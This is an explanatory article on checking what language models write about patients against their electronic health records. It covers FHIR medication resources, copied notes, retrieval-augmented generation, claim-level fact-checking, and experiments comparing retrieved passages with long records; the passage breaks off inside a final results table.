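# Checking what language models write about patients against their health records, and what goes wrong when evidence is missing

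## What a patient record holds and how a model's text is tied to it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's care at a hospital or clinic. Hospitals now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise these files, answer questions about them and draft new notes. A model's training data contains nothing about the particular patient, so whatever the model writes about her has to come from her record. Grounding means tying each statement about her to evidence in that record.

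A grounded statement can agree with everything the system consulted and still be wrong about the patient. The record may be incomplete or out of date, or the system may have consulted only part of it.

### Structured data and clinical notes

A patient record contains structured data and clinical notes. The structured data are table entries, such as laboratory values, medication orders and diagnosis codes, which a program can look up by field and date. The notes are free text, including progress notes, discharge summaries and imaging reports. They hold medical information that the tables lack, according to *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of 46 models, but they are often long and disorganised.

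The structured data and the notes in a patient record overlap, but each contains information the other lacks. Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* when they asked models which antibiotics a patient had received for a serious infection. The hospital's table lists every drug that staff administer, with times, but it also includes antibiotics for other conditions. Specialists record in their notes which drug was for which condition. Diagnoses, by contrast, may be missing from the notes. A discharge summary may mention a kidney transplant but leave out the kidney disease, since any doctor can infer it. The billing codes include the disease, along with things of little interest to the treating doctors, such as a bruise.

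Hospitals run different software, so they need a common format for exchanging records. The usual one is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). The standards body HL7 maintains it, and ONC, the US government's health IT office, describes it as widely used. FHIR is built from units called resources, with separate types for patients, test results, medicines and so on.

Medicines alone have several resources. A MedicationRequest is an order. A MedicationDispense is a supply handed over, usually by a pharmacy. A MedicationAdministration is a dose that the patient actually took or received. A MedicationStatement is a report that the patient takes the drug, once took it or will take it. According to HL7's *Resource MedicationStatement*, the reader knows only that "a source has reported" this. The source may be the patient's memory or the label on a bottle. In the current release, only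 the drug, the person and a status are required. The status describes the entry (recorded, draft or entered in error), not the treatment. The dates, the name of the source and a field for whether the patient is really taking the drug are optional.

MITRE's *The FHIR Specification*, a guide for programmers, sensibly recommends looking at the orders first to find a patient's active medications. But an order is only evidence of what a doctor prescribed, and no single field shows for certain whether the patient takes the drug today.

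Privacy law and ethics make real records hard to share, so much of the published research relies on one public collection, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version that many experiments still use. It covers critical-care patients at a single large hospital and includes structured data and notes. Its successor, described in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), draws on records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying the database in plain language, reports that MIMIC-IV holds about 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays. Researchers need credentials to use MIMIC-IV, and the notes come with identifying details removed.

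Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built *VeriFact*, a system that checks each statement in a text against the patient's clinical notes. They point out that MIMIC-III has intensive-care notes and radiology and cardiology reports but no notes from other wards or outpatient clinics. This gap matters for any study of missing evidence, because the doctor who wrote the original discharge summary could read those notes and talk to the patient, while a program working from MIMIC-III can do neither.

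### Long records and copied text

Patient records have grown far beyond what a doctor can read before seeing a patient. *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024) counted the notes available to emergency doctors at 730,968 visits in one Wisconsin health system between 2006 and 2023. The median visit had 5 notes and 1,735 words in 2006, the year the records system went live, and 359 notes and 58,662 words in 2022. In 19.12% of visits from January 2022 to January 2023, the notes ran to more than 206,052 words, the length of *Moby Dick*. Emergency doctors often see three or more new patients an hour, which leaves at most about 20 minutes for each patient, including time to read the notes.

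Record length limits models too. They process text in tokens, or word fragments, and the context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once. The median record in 2022 was 98,308 tokens long, and at a quarter of visits the record exceeded 279,576 tokens. Patterson and colleagues compared these lengths with the 128,000-token window of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models accept more, but the counts leave out laboratory and imaging reports and everything written at other organisations, so the full records are longer.

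A very sick patient can have a short record. In 2022–23, 6.42% of visits had no earlier notes. Over the whole period, the median number of earlier notes was 352 for patients with a primary care doctor inside the health system, 44 for those without one, and 4 for those who arrived by helicopter. Much of the helicopter patients' history is presumably in other hospitals' files.

Much of the text in patient records is repeated. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and marked every run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates. The method misses paraphrase, so the real share is probably higher, though some of the matches may be standard template wording.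 Duplicates rose from 33.0% of the text in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the collection begins in January 2015 and the first notes had few earlier ones to match.

Doctors have reason to copy from earlier notes, because the software requires a new note for each encounter and readers will miss a fact that is still true unless someone copies it into the latest one. Errors get copied too, and Steinkamp and colleagues warn that they can multiply until nobody can correct every copy.

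In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) measured how much of trainee doctors' progress notes was copied in one intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. The share rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes from 2022 with orders, test results and medication records, and found at least one error in 149 of the notes (86%). Of the 521 errors, 320 were omissions, such as a plan that did not mention an antibiotic on order. In another 143, the text conflicted with the orders or results. The remaining 58 were outdated statements, such as a note that still described doctors stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, after they had restarted it.

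One reviewer's findings in one unit are weak evidence for a general rate, and it is debatable whether a missing order is a copying error. Of the three kinds of error, only outdated statements were more frequent in notes with more copied text, and that correlation was weak (0.22).

### Searching the record before the model writes

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) handles long records by using a program to search for relevant passages and giving the model only those. Myers and colleagues used a simple version on hospital stays whose notes averaged between 74,000 and 108,000 tokens, depending on the task.

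1. The program cuts the notes into passages of 128 tokens. The passages overlap, so that a sentence that straddles one boundary has a chance of appearing whole in a neighbouring passage.
2. A second, smaller model (an embedding model) turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training has arranged things so that texts close in meaning get vectors that point in similar directions.
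3. The same model turns a query into a vector. For the antibiotics task the query was "What antibiotics is the patient taking?"
4. The program scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector *p* and the query's vector *q*, which is *q·p* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖). The closer the score is to 1, the better the match.
5. The program inserts the 20, 40 or 60 best passages into the prompt, together with the instructions, and the language model writes its answer.

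Sixty passages come to at most 7,680 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average stay.

Two properties of this procedure cause problems later. The score measures how close a passage is in subject to the query, so "continue warfarin" and "warfarin stopped" may both rank high for a query about warfarin, and the score doesn't show which is current. The program also returns the 60 highest-scoring passages even if none of them contains the answer.

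### Checking the text afterwards

RAG gives the model evidence before it writes but cannot guarantee that the model's sentences follow from that evidence, so some systems also check the finished text. The check usually starts by splitting the text into atomic claims, each of which states one fact and can be checked alone. The system then gathers evidence from the record for each claim, and a second step uses a language model, called a model judge, to label the claim. The label is Supported if the evidence backs the claim, Not Supported if the evidence contradicts it or only partly backs it, and Not Addressed if the evidence does not mention it.

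In an example from Chung and colleagues, a generated summary attributed a man's intubation to worsening septic shock. The nurses had written that he was intubated for a procedure, so the verdict was Not Supported. The summary also stated that he arrived with vomiting, which none of the retrieved notes mentioned, so the verdict on that claim was Not Addressed. The distinction between these verdicts is not always clear. In the same output, a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, was judged Not Supported because the notes did not mention it, which by the definitions looks more like Not Addressed.

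All three verdicts describe how a claim relates to the evidence supplied, not whether it is true of the patient. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a review of 157 studies of RAG in health care. They count a study as testing grounding only if it compared the output with the retrieved evidence; a comparison with an outside answer key does not count. By that definition, 116 of the studies (73.9%) did not test grounding. Seventeen (10.8%) checked individual claims or statements, and nine (5.7%) tested what a system does when pieces of evidence conflict. Only 21 (13.4%) explicitly retrieved from health records.

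### An invented patient, and seven ways for evidence to fail

This example, which later sections also use, describes an invented patient. She is 71 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause clots and strokes. Her hospital's medication list has included warfarin since 2024. Warfarin prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. In March 2026 doctors at another hospital wrote in a letter that they had stopped it after a gastrointestinal bleed. In June 2026 a doctor at her own hospital copied "on warfarin" forward from an older note. Last week a blood test put her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, at 28. A value below 30 means severely reduced function, which affects the choice and dose of any replacement for warfarin. A model summarising her record drafts the sentence "She takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation."

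The sentence contains at least two atomic claims, a true one that she has atrial fibrillation and a false one that she takes warfarin. A doctor who relies on the false claim may think she is protected against a stroke when she is not, or may renew a drug that has already made her bleed.

Doctors stopped the warfarin in March, and this fact would correct the draft. The table shows the ways evidence for it can fail, with slight changes to the story where necessary. The last column is about checking the draft against her own hospital's notes.

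| Failure | In her case | Can the check detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | The doctors told her to stop, and nobody wrote it down. | No |
| Held elsewhere | The letter is only in the other hospital's system. | No |
| Not loaded | Her hospital has the letter as a scan, but the software passes only typed notes to the model. | Only if the checker reads scans too |
| Not retrieved | The letter is among the searchable notes but ranks 75th, and the program takes 60 passages. | Yes, if the checker's own search finds the letter |
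| Retrieved but ignored | The letter is in the prompt, and the model writes the sentence anyway. | Yes, if the judge gives the letter more weight than the June note |
| Outdated | The medication list was right in 2024 and has been wrong since March. | Only if a later note contradicts the list |
| Wrong | The June note was already false when the doctor signed it. | Only if another note contradicts it |

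The check is strongest when the hospital has the letter in a form that the checker can read. A search based on the claim "she takes warfarin" may well find a letter that a broad query for a summary missed. The judge must still resolve a conflict, because the June note supports the claim and the letter contradicts it. The June note is also newer, so a rule of trusting the latest entry picks the false one. The judge would have to notice that the June wording repeats a note from before the bleed and adds no new observation.

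When the letter is unavailable, the check does more harm than just missing an error. The June note alone is enough for a verdict of Supported, so the false sentence appears to have been independently confirmed. If a doctor who has spoken to the patient corrects the draft to "Another hospital stopped her warfarin in March 2026 after a bleed", the true sentence comes back as Not Addressed or Not Supported, because no note at her own hospital mentions the bleed. Chung and colleagues call statements extracted from the record "facts" because they consider them "known truths about the patient". It is hard to build a checker without assuming this, but the assumption is wrong for the June note.

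A hospital may be able to fetch a letter like hers through a health information exchange, a network for getting a patient's records from other institutions. Most American hospitals belong to one. ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) reports that in 2025, 94% of hospitals could search for outside records electronically and 93% received summaries of care, but 79% integrated what they received into their own records. These figures cover hospitals that do such things at all and don't measure how many letters arrive. Routine use is lower. ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals* (2024) reports that in 2023, 71% of hospitals had routine access to the outside information they needed, while 42% said that their clinicians often used it. Integration matters most for a model, because a letter that a doctor can open in a separate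 viewer may never enter the text that the program searches.

The eGFR of 28 is a different problem, because the draft leaves it out. The value is recent and correct, it is in the structured data, and any doctor choosing a replacement for warfarin would want it. Leaving it out is an omission, meaning that a clinically relevant fact is in the record but missing from the generated text. A claim-by-claim check will not find it, because the draft makes no claim about her kidneys.

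## Answers drawn from medical literature without the patient's record

Most research on medical RAG is about systems that search published sources, such as guidelines and journal articles, instead of patient records. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies, of which 119 (75.8%) used public sources, alone or mixed with private ones. A citation from a system that searches only published sources can show that a statement is true in general, but not that it fits a particular patient, because a guideline contains nothing about that patient.

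Suppose a doctor asks such a system what a 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation should take to prevent a stroke. A plausible answer is rivaroxaban, a newer anti-clotting drug, at the standard dose of 20 mg a day. Guidelines back the drug and its label backs the dose, so a check against the literature finds both claims Supported. But the invented patient from the previous section has had a gastrointestinal bleed, and her eGFR is 28. The bleed is a reason to consider a different drug, since rivaroxaban causes more gastrointestinal bleeding than some alternatives. If she does take it, her kidney function is very probably poor enough that the label lowers the dose to 15 mg.

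Both exceptions are also in the literature. A careful answer would list them as conditions, but the doctor would still have to notice that they apply. A system that had the two facts could search for the exceptions directly.

*LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical models, includes a category for advice that follows a guideline but is "theoretically correct but clinically inappropriate" for the patient. Models seem to misapply guidelines fairly rarely when they have both the patient's story and the right guideline. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), the rate of misapplied cutoffs, contraindications and subgroup rules was 0.82% when the model received only the relevant excerpt and 1.99% when it received the whole guideline. In one case of suspected late Lyme disease, the guideline allowed only one type of antibody test after four weeks.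 The model followed this rule with the excerpt but ordered two types with the full guideline.

*Position* (2026), a critique of how medical AI treats outcomes, discusses a treatment plan that OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, produced retrospectively for a patient at the Mayo Clinic. The plan followed guidelines but missed a prescribing cascade, in which doctors prescribe one drug to treat the side effects of another. It called for raising the dose of furosemide, a diuretic, instead of lowering it. This is a single case, but a guideline citation would make this kind of error look credible.

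### Retrieval, selection and response

Literature retrieval also has trouble with questions that don't involve a particular record. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical students, residents and fellows make 80,482 judgements about answers to 200 questions. Half the questions came from real patients on an online consultation platform, and half were cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered each question with and without RAG. The standard for each question was a list of facts that an adequate answer had to contain, with 1,924 facts in all.

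A retrieval program searched PubMed (a database of medical papers), textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia, and returned 16 passages per question. Only 21.8% of the passages even partly supported an essential fact, and 31% of the questions had no such passage. On average, the passages for a question together covered 40.7% of its essential facts.

The researchers next examined selection, meaning which of the retrieved passages the models cited. Of the passages cited, 41.3% of GPT-4o's and 43.0% of Llama's were relevant. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it had received, and Llama about a quarter. Some references matched no retrieved passage (11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's). When the researchers looked up a sample of Llama's unmatched references, they could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of them.

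The responses were slightly less accurate with retrieval. The share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a difference of only two answers, which means little. Agreement between graders on factual accuracy was only moderate. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but did not address safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. Llama also covered fewer of the essential facts for which the search found no evidence, 39.4% with retrieval compared with 46.7% without it.

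Kim and colleagues then searched with the model's own draft answer instead of the question, and trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. With both changes, all nine models they tried did better on exam questions than with ordinary RAG, but the two strongest did no better than without retrieval. On published clinical cases from the *JAMA* journals, ordinary RAG lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, and the improved version still left it 1.0 point below its score without RAG. A likely reason is that strong models have already learned most of what is in textbooks and older papers, so retrieved passages add little and can still lead to wrong answers.

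The study's 2,019 dermatology consultations from the Yale New Haven Health System come closer to testing whether an answer fits the individual patient. The models received the text of the consultation note up to the doctor's assessment, without photographs, and listed likely diagnoses. The researchers compared these with the diagnoses that the consultation service had recorded, so a diagnosis that was only reasonable in general did not count. Compared with using no RAG, ordinary RAG raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's first guess by 8.2 percentage points, and the improved version raised it by 10.5. The larger Llama-3.1-70B gained 5.3 points from the improved version but showed no clear gain from ordinary RAG. The researchers could not include GPT-5.4 in this test because of hospital rules on data.

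Literature retrieval can help with an individual patient, at least for weaker models, once a doctor has written the relevant facts into a note. The search covered only the literature, and the models received one note per patient, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a relevant fact is elsewhere in the record. In a blinded review of 40 of the cases, Llama-3.1-8B missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether or not it had retrieved passages.

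### Checking answers against guidelines

If retrieval is this unreliable, an obvious remedy is to check the finished answer. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) did this with guidelines on prostate and breast cancer in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Their main system used GPT-4o for every step. The model answered each question from the seven closest guideline passages. It then checked each atomic claim in its answer (typically about seven claims) against seven newly retrieved passages and labelled it true or false. It rewrote the false claims and checked them again, for up to three rounds, then rewrote the whole answer to include the corrections.

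Medical experts then judged the labels and the final answers. The table gives the results for the cancer questions. Hallucinations here are statements that are wrong and contradict established knowledge.

| Questions | Hallucinations detected | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, also used to tune the method | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 38% | 10% | 0% |
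| 40 real cases from a tumour board | 25% | 50% | 7.5% |

The 80% detection rate in the abstract is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions used for tuning. All these rates are based on only a few cases, because hallucinations made up only 1% to 2% of GPT-4o's claims. The improvement in half of the tumour-board answers is more impressive, because these questions were the most realistic and no guideline passage answered them directly.

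Guidelines do not mention the individual patient, so a check against guidelines alone would reject every true statement about her. Vladika and colleagues avoid this by also treating the question as a reference source. That is sensible, but it means the question's claims about the patient are checked only against the question. If a doctor copies "on warfarin" from an old medication list into the question, the check marks the claim that the patient takes warfarin as true. If the doctor leaves out her eGFR of 28, the model has no reason, from the question or the guidelines, to reject the full dose of rivaroxaban.

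### The same questions with and without a record

In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues at Google Research (2026) measured how much worse a model's answers are without the patient's record. They paired 2,257 health questions with real, de-identified records. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question with no record, with a basic summary (demographics, conditions and medications) and with full clinical notes. The study isolated the effect of giving the model the patient's information, but did not compare retrieving literature with retrieving records.

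Clinicians who had the patient's record rated the answers to 95 of the questions on a scale from −1 to 1. Mean helpfulness was 0.13 without the record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with full notes. Mean agreement with medical consensus was 0.90, 0.94 and 0.91 respectively, with no significant difference. A check against the literature would therefore have found little wrong with the answers written without the record, even though they were much less helpful to the patient. When one user asked how to sleep better with insomnia, the model did not suggest stopping any of the medicines in the user's record, a suggestion the clinicians thought was probably relevant.

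The design somewhat favours answers that use the patient's record. Raters who can see a patient's history will mark down an answer that ignores it, and the researchers had matched the questions to records for plausibility. The gap may be a different size in ordinary use, but answers that use the record would probably still be rated higher.

Giving the model the patient's record also caused new errors. The model sometimes treated discontinued drugs as current. When asked about mammogram results that were missing from the summary, the model made them up. When asked how to treat skin redness, it considered only causes already in the patient's record, and clinicians flagged the answer as potentially harmful.

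This last error is a reason to search the literature alone when the question is general. The warnings on a drug's current label and the changes in a new guideline don't depend on who is asking, so the record can only distract the model. Leaving it out also avoids sending private data to another system. Kim and colleagues argue that retrieval still helps strong models when the information was unavailable in training, such as recent guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and patient records.

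The wording of a question does not show whether it is general. "What are the common signs and symptoms of syphilis?" sounds general, but in Sayres and colleagues' study it came with a record of a possible exposure in an earlier year, which a clinician faulted the model for not mentioning.

### Joining the record and the literature

Several hospitals now use systems that can draw on both medical literature and the patient's record. These systems differ a good deal in which patient data they give the model.

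*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels. It runs inside Epic, a widely used records system, and uses an open model on the hospital's own server. The model always receives the patient's age and sex, active allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations, with the date of each clinical entry. The program adds up to 20 of the hospital's own notes and reports, within a limit of 50,000 characters. It can also fetch the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from a regional health information exchange. For general knowledge, the assistant searches the hospital's procedures and a selected part of PubMed.

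With this arrangement, the model would have a fair chance of receiving the letter about the invented patient's bleed, provided that the other hospital shared it and ten newer documents had not displaced it. The program does not send laboratory values as structured data, so the model would receive her eGFR only if one of the selected documents included it.

Twenty-eight doctors tried the assistant in a month-long pilot, with outside documents and literature search available only in the last week. The hospital then opened it to all its doctors, nurses and students, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it between May and October 2025. Griot and colleagues did not measure accuracy or patient outcomes, and doctors in the pilot rated only 47 of 815 answers, 22 of them negatively.

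Two of the pilot comments concern anticoagulants. In one, the doctor thought the model had confused preventive doses with treatment doses. In the other, the model rightly concluded that the patient needed an anticoagulant and close monitoring, but got several parts of a published bleeding-risk score wrong. It had found the patient's raw data but misread what the score counts as bleeding. Applying a score requires both the facts about the patient and a correct understanding of the general rule.

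A tool that opens inside the records system may not read the patient's record. Mount Sinai (2026), a New York health system, announced in March that its doctors, nurses and pharmacists could open OpenEvidence inside Epic and get answers from peer-reviewed literature and guidelines. It did not mention any transfer of patient data to the tool. If there is none, the doctor has to know about the bleed and type it in. Cedars-Sinai (2026), a Los Angeles health system, announced a closer connection in May, which lets OpenEvidence use a patient's earlier procedures, other illnesses, medications, allergies and "other health data recorded over time". Cedars-Sinai did not specify whether that includes laboratory values and notes.

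The broadest access comes from the connection between Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI introduced in September in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the model can read clinical notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results, but cannot change them. The data it receives depends on how the hospital has configured Epic and on what the user is allowed to see. A separate plugin searches nine public sources, including PubMed and the drug labels in DailyMed, but has no access to charts. A doctor with both could get the eGFR through the Epic plugin and the dosing rule through the search plugin.

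OpenAI reports that physicians tested the model with connected records on 27 clinical uses and judged the response safe in 99.1% of their 4,363 ratings. The company did not publish how often the responses left out something important that was in the record.

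## How much of the record the model is shown: two experiments

A system with access to a patient's whole record can give the model everything that fits in the context window, only the latest notes, or passages that a search program picks out. Evidence can go missing because the model never receives it or fails to use it. Supplying more text reduces the first risk but can increase the second.

Two experiments on real records measured these losses. One used three tasks to compare showing models retrieved passages with showing them recent notes. In the other, models answered the same clinical questions with different amounts of the same patient's record.

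### Retrieved passages and recent notes

Myers and colleagues used the retrieval procedure set out earlier. For each task they took 200 hospital stays, all at least seven days long. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini and the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each model received either the 20, 40 or 60 best-matching passages or the most recent notes. The limit on recent notes was either similar to the length of the passages (3,000, 5,500 or 8,000 tokens) or much larger (64,000 or 128,000 tokens). The largest limit could fit an average stay in full.

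The imaging task was to list the scans a patient had during the stay. The answer key came from the hospital's table of procedures, and a scan counted as correct if its type matched and its date was within a day. The antibiotic task was to reproduce the dated drug history that infectious-disease specialists write for a patient with a serious infection, without seeing the specialists' notes. The diagnosis task was to list the main conditions that doctors treated.

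The imaging and diagnosis scores are F1 scores, calculated as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the model's answers that are correct and recall *R* is the share of the correct answers that the model finds. A model needs high precision and high recall to score well. The antibiotic score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of days in both the specialist's and the model's date ranges divided by the number in either. If the specialist gives days 1 to 10 and the model gives days 6 to 15, they share 5 days out of 15, and the score is 0.33. The table shows all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

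| Task | Model | Recent notes, 8,000 tokens | 60 retrieved passages | Recent notes, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | GPT-4o-mini | 18.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 |
| Scans | o4-mini | 22.2 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Scans | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 75.3 | 77.1 |
| Antibiotic dates | GPT-4o-mini | 42.8 | 51.8 | 50.7 |
| Antibiotic dates | o4-mini | 55.3 | 58.6 | 61.1 |
| Antibiotic dates | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
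| Diagnoses | GPT-4o-mini | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Diagnoses | o4-mini | 41.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Diagnoses | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.8 | 39.8 | 38.5 |

Retrieval improved the lists of scans at least 3.75-fold over equal amounts of recent notes, for every model across the three short inputs. With recent notes, the models mostly omitted scans rather than making false statements. When o4-mini was given 8,000 tokens of recent notes, 79% of the scans it listed were correct, so a claim-by-claim check would have passed most of its list, but it found only 13% of the scans in the answer key. With 60 retrieved passages, 85% of the scans it listed were correct, and it found 65% of those in the answer key.

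For antibiotic dates, retrieval scored 30% to 35% higher than giving the model the same amount of recent notes. It also beat the 46.5 scored by a simple program that copied every antibiotic from the hospital's table of administered drugs. Doubling the text from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered the scores of both GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. When only the drug names counted, all three models did better with 60 retrieved passages than with 128,000 tokens.

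An analysis of the antibiotic errors shows two reasons a model may never receive the evidence. For 22.4% of the drugs examined, the notes did not contain enough information to establish the drug and its exact dates, usually because the patient had come from another hospital, so selecting different passages from these notes would not have helped. Separately, when the program returned only 20 passages, it missed useful information for 32% of the drugs.

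Neither retrieval nor longer inputs consistently improved results for diagnoses. This is probably partly because doctors repeat the main diagnoses in one progress note after another, so the latest notes already contain most of them. By contrast, doctors mention a scan around the day it took place, so the last few notes omit earlier scans. They also describe scans in predictable words, which lets a query such as "X-ray, CT, MRI" find them. The query "What are the patient's diagnoses?" is too broad to pick out particular passages.

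Whether longer inputs help also depends on the answer key. Myers and colleagues used a model to cut the billing codes down to the diagnoses that mattered most in the discharge summary, and doctors can reasonably disagree about which those are. Longer inputs did help when answers were scored against the full list of billing codes, which includes minor conditions. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 30.7 with 3,000 tokens of recent notes to 41.8 with 128,000. A short input may therefore be enough to identify the main problems but miss many of the minor ones.

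Retrieval is particularly weak on questions about change over time. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval with full notes on questions about MIMIC patients. For 47 questions about topics such as a patient's clinical status or discharge instructions, retrieval gave the better answer 62% of the time and the full notes 28%. For 41 questions that required following events in order or comparing visits, the full notes gave the better answer 54% of the time and retrieval 37%. The samples are small and the comparison relied on automatic scores, but the difference makes sense, because separate passages can each be relevant and still leave out what happened between them.

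### The same decision with more or less of the record

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of loss more directly. Its 1,500 multiple-choice questions were built from the records of 976 pregnancies at one hospital. Each question is about a decision at a particular point in a pregnancy, and the model is shown nothing from after that point. A language model extracted decision rules from textbooks and guidelines, and software matched the rules to patients. Three resident doctors checked 100 of the questions. By majority vote, they judged 96 of the official answers correct, one wrong and three uncertain.

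Some of the questions concern intrahepatic cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver disorder that causes itching. The right decision depends on the patient's symptoms, bile acids, liver enzymes and stage of pregnancy. A model has to find these facts, check that they date from the relevant weeks and put them together.

Seventeen models answered each question with only the key evidence, with all the records from the day of the decision, and with the full history up to that point. The average history was 30,800 tokens long and included 479 laboratory results and 25 notes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

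| Model | Key evidence only | One day's records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.4 | 52.7 | 59.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

All 17 models did worse with the full history than with the key evidence alone, by between 7.6 and 22.7 percentage points. The full history includes the key evidence, so as long as it fits in the context window, the drop comes from evidence that the model received but did not use properly. Gemini-3-Flash dropped by 10.4 points, and it got 20.9% of the questions wrong even when given only the key evidence. Better access to the record would not fix those remaining errors, which come from gaps in medical knowledge or reasoning, or from faulty questions.

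The scores for one day's records reflect both losses, because evidence from earlier visits may be missing and the model still has to search the day's entries. Fourteen of the 17 models did better with the full history, but often not by much. Gemini-3-Flash gained 1.6 points and Qwen3.5-4B gained 6.7. The rest of the history supplies missing evidence but also gives the model far more to search.

Three models, including the small medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B, did worse with the full history than with one day's records. Xiang and colleagues link this to context windows of less than 256,000 tokens. But window size alone does not explain the result, because two other models with windows of 131,000 tokens improved, and the average history would fill less than half of any of the 17 models' windows.

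Real systems are unlikely to reach the key-evidence score, because a model given only the relevant facts doesn't have to work out which facts are relevant. A model can also sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly without the evidence. In AlMannaa and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered 59% of one set of multiple-choice questions correctly with no notes. Some of the correct answers in *ObGynLongBench* may therefore depend little on the record.

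Giving a model only the relevant notes also helped when it wrote its own answers. AlMannaa and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B either the discharge summaries relevant to a question or all of the patient's notes. Its correctness score was 76.0 with the relevant summaries and 67.9 with all the notes.

### Long histories and scattered evidence

The models' accuracy in *ObGynLongBench* fell as the histories got longer. Xiang and colleagues also had a language model grade how well six of the models used the key evidence in their explanations, and those grades fell too. Length may not be the only cause, because patients with longer histories may also have more complicated pregnancies.

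Longer records affect some models more than others. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell only slightly as records got longer, while the much smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's fell sharply. That comparison also used different patients at each record length.

Models also scored lower on average when the evidence was spread over time. Xiang and colleagues divided the questions into those that need one obvious fact, those that combine several facts from the same visit or period, and those that need evidence from earlier visits or a trend over time. The 17 models averaged about 61%, 59% and 54% on the three types. Gemini-3-Flash scored 66.0%, 71.5% and 65.0%, so combining facts from one visit or period is not necessarily harder for a stronger model than finding a single fact. Questions about long-term trends may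 also be harder medically, regardless of how much of the record the model has to search.

For some models, errors tended to cluster in the same patients, which average accuracy doesn't show. Among 240 patients with two questions each, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the second correctly 61.4% of the time when it had got the first right and 48.8% when it had got the first wrong. The gap was much smaller for Gemini-3-Flash (67.3% and 66.7%).

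### Searching more than once

Xiang and colleagues next kept the full history available and changed how three Qwen3.5 models read it. The most successful method was an agent, a model that can use tools repeatedly and decide what to do next. The agent first read the question and identified the decision it had to make. It then looked up basic facts about the patient and searched the history for relevant evidence. Each search returned five passages by default, and the agent could use them to write its next query. It could take up to 20 turns.

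| Method | All questions (% correct) | Questions needing evidence over time (% correct) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full history | 59.6 | 56.4 | 30,951 |
| Read it as page images | 52.7 | 49.0 | 11,433 |
| Search once | 58.9 | 56.8 | 4,308 |
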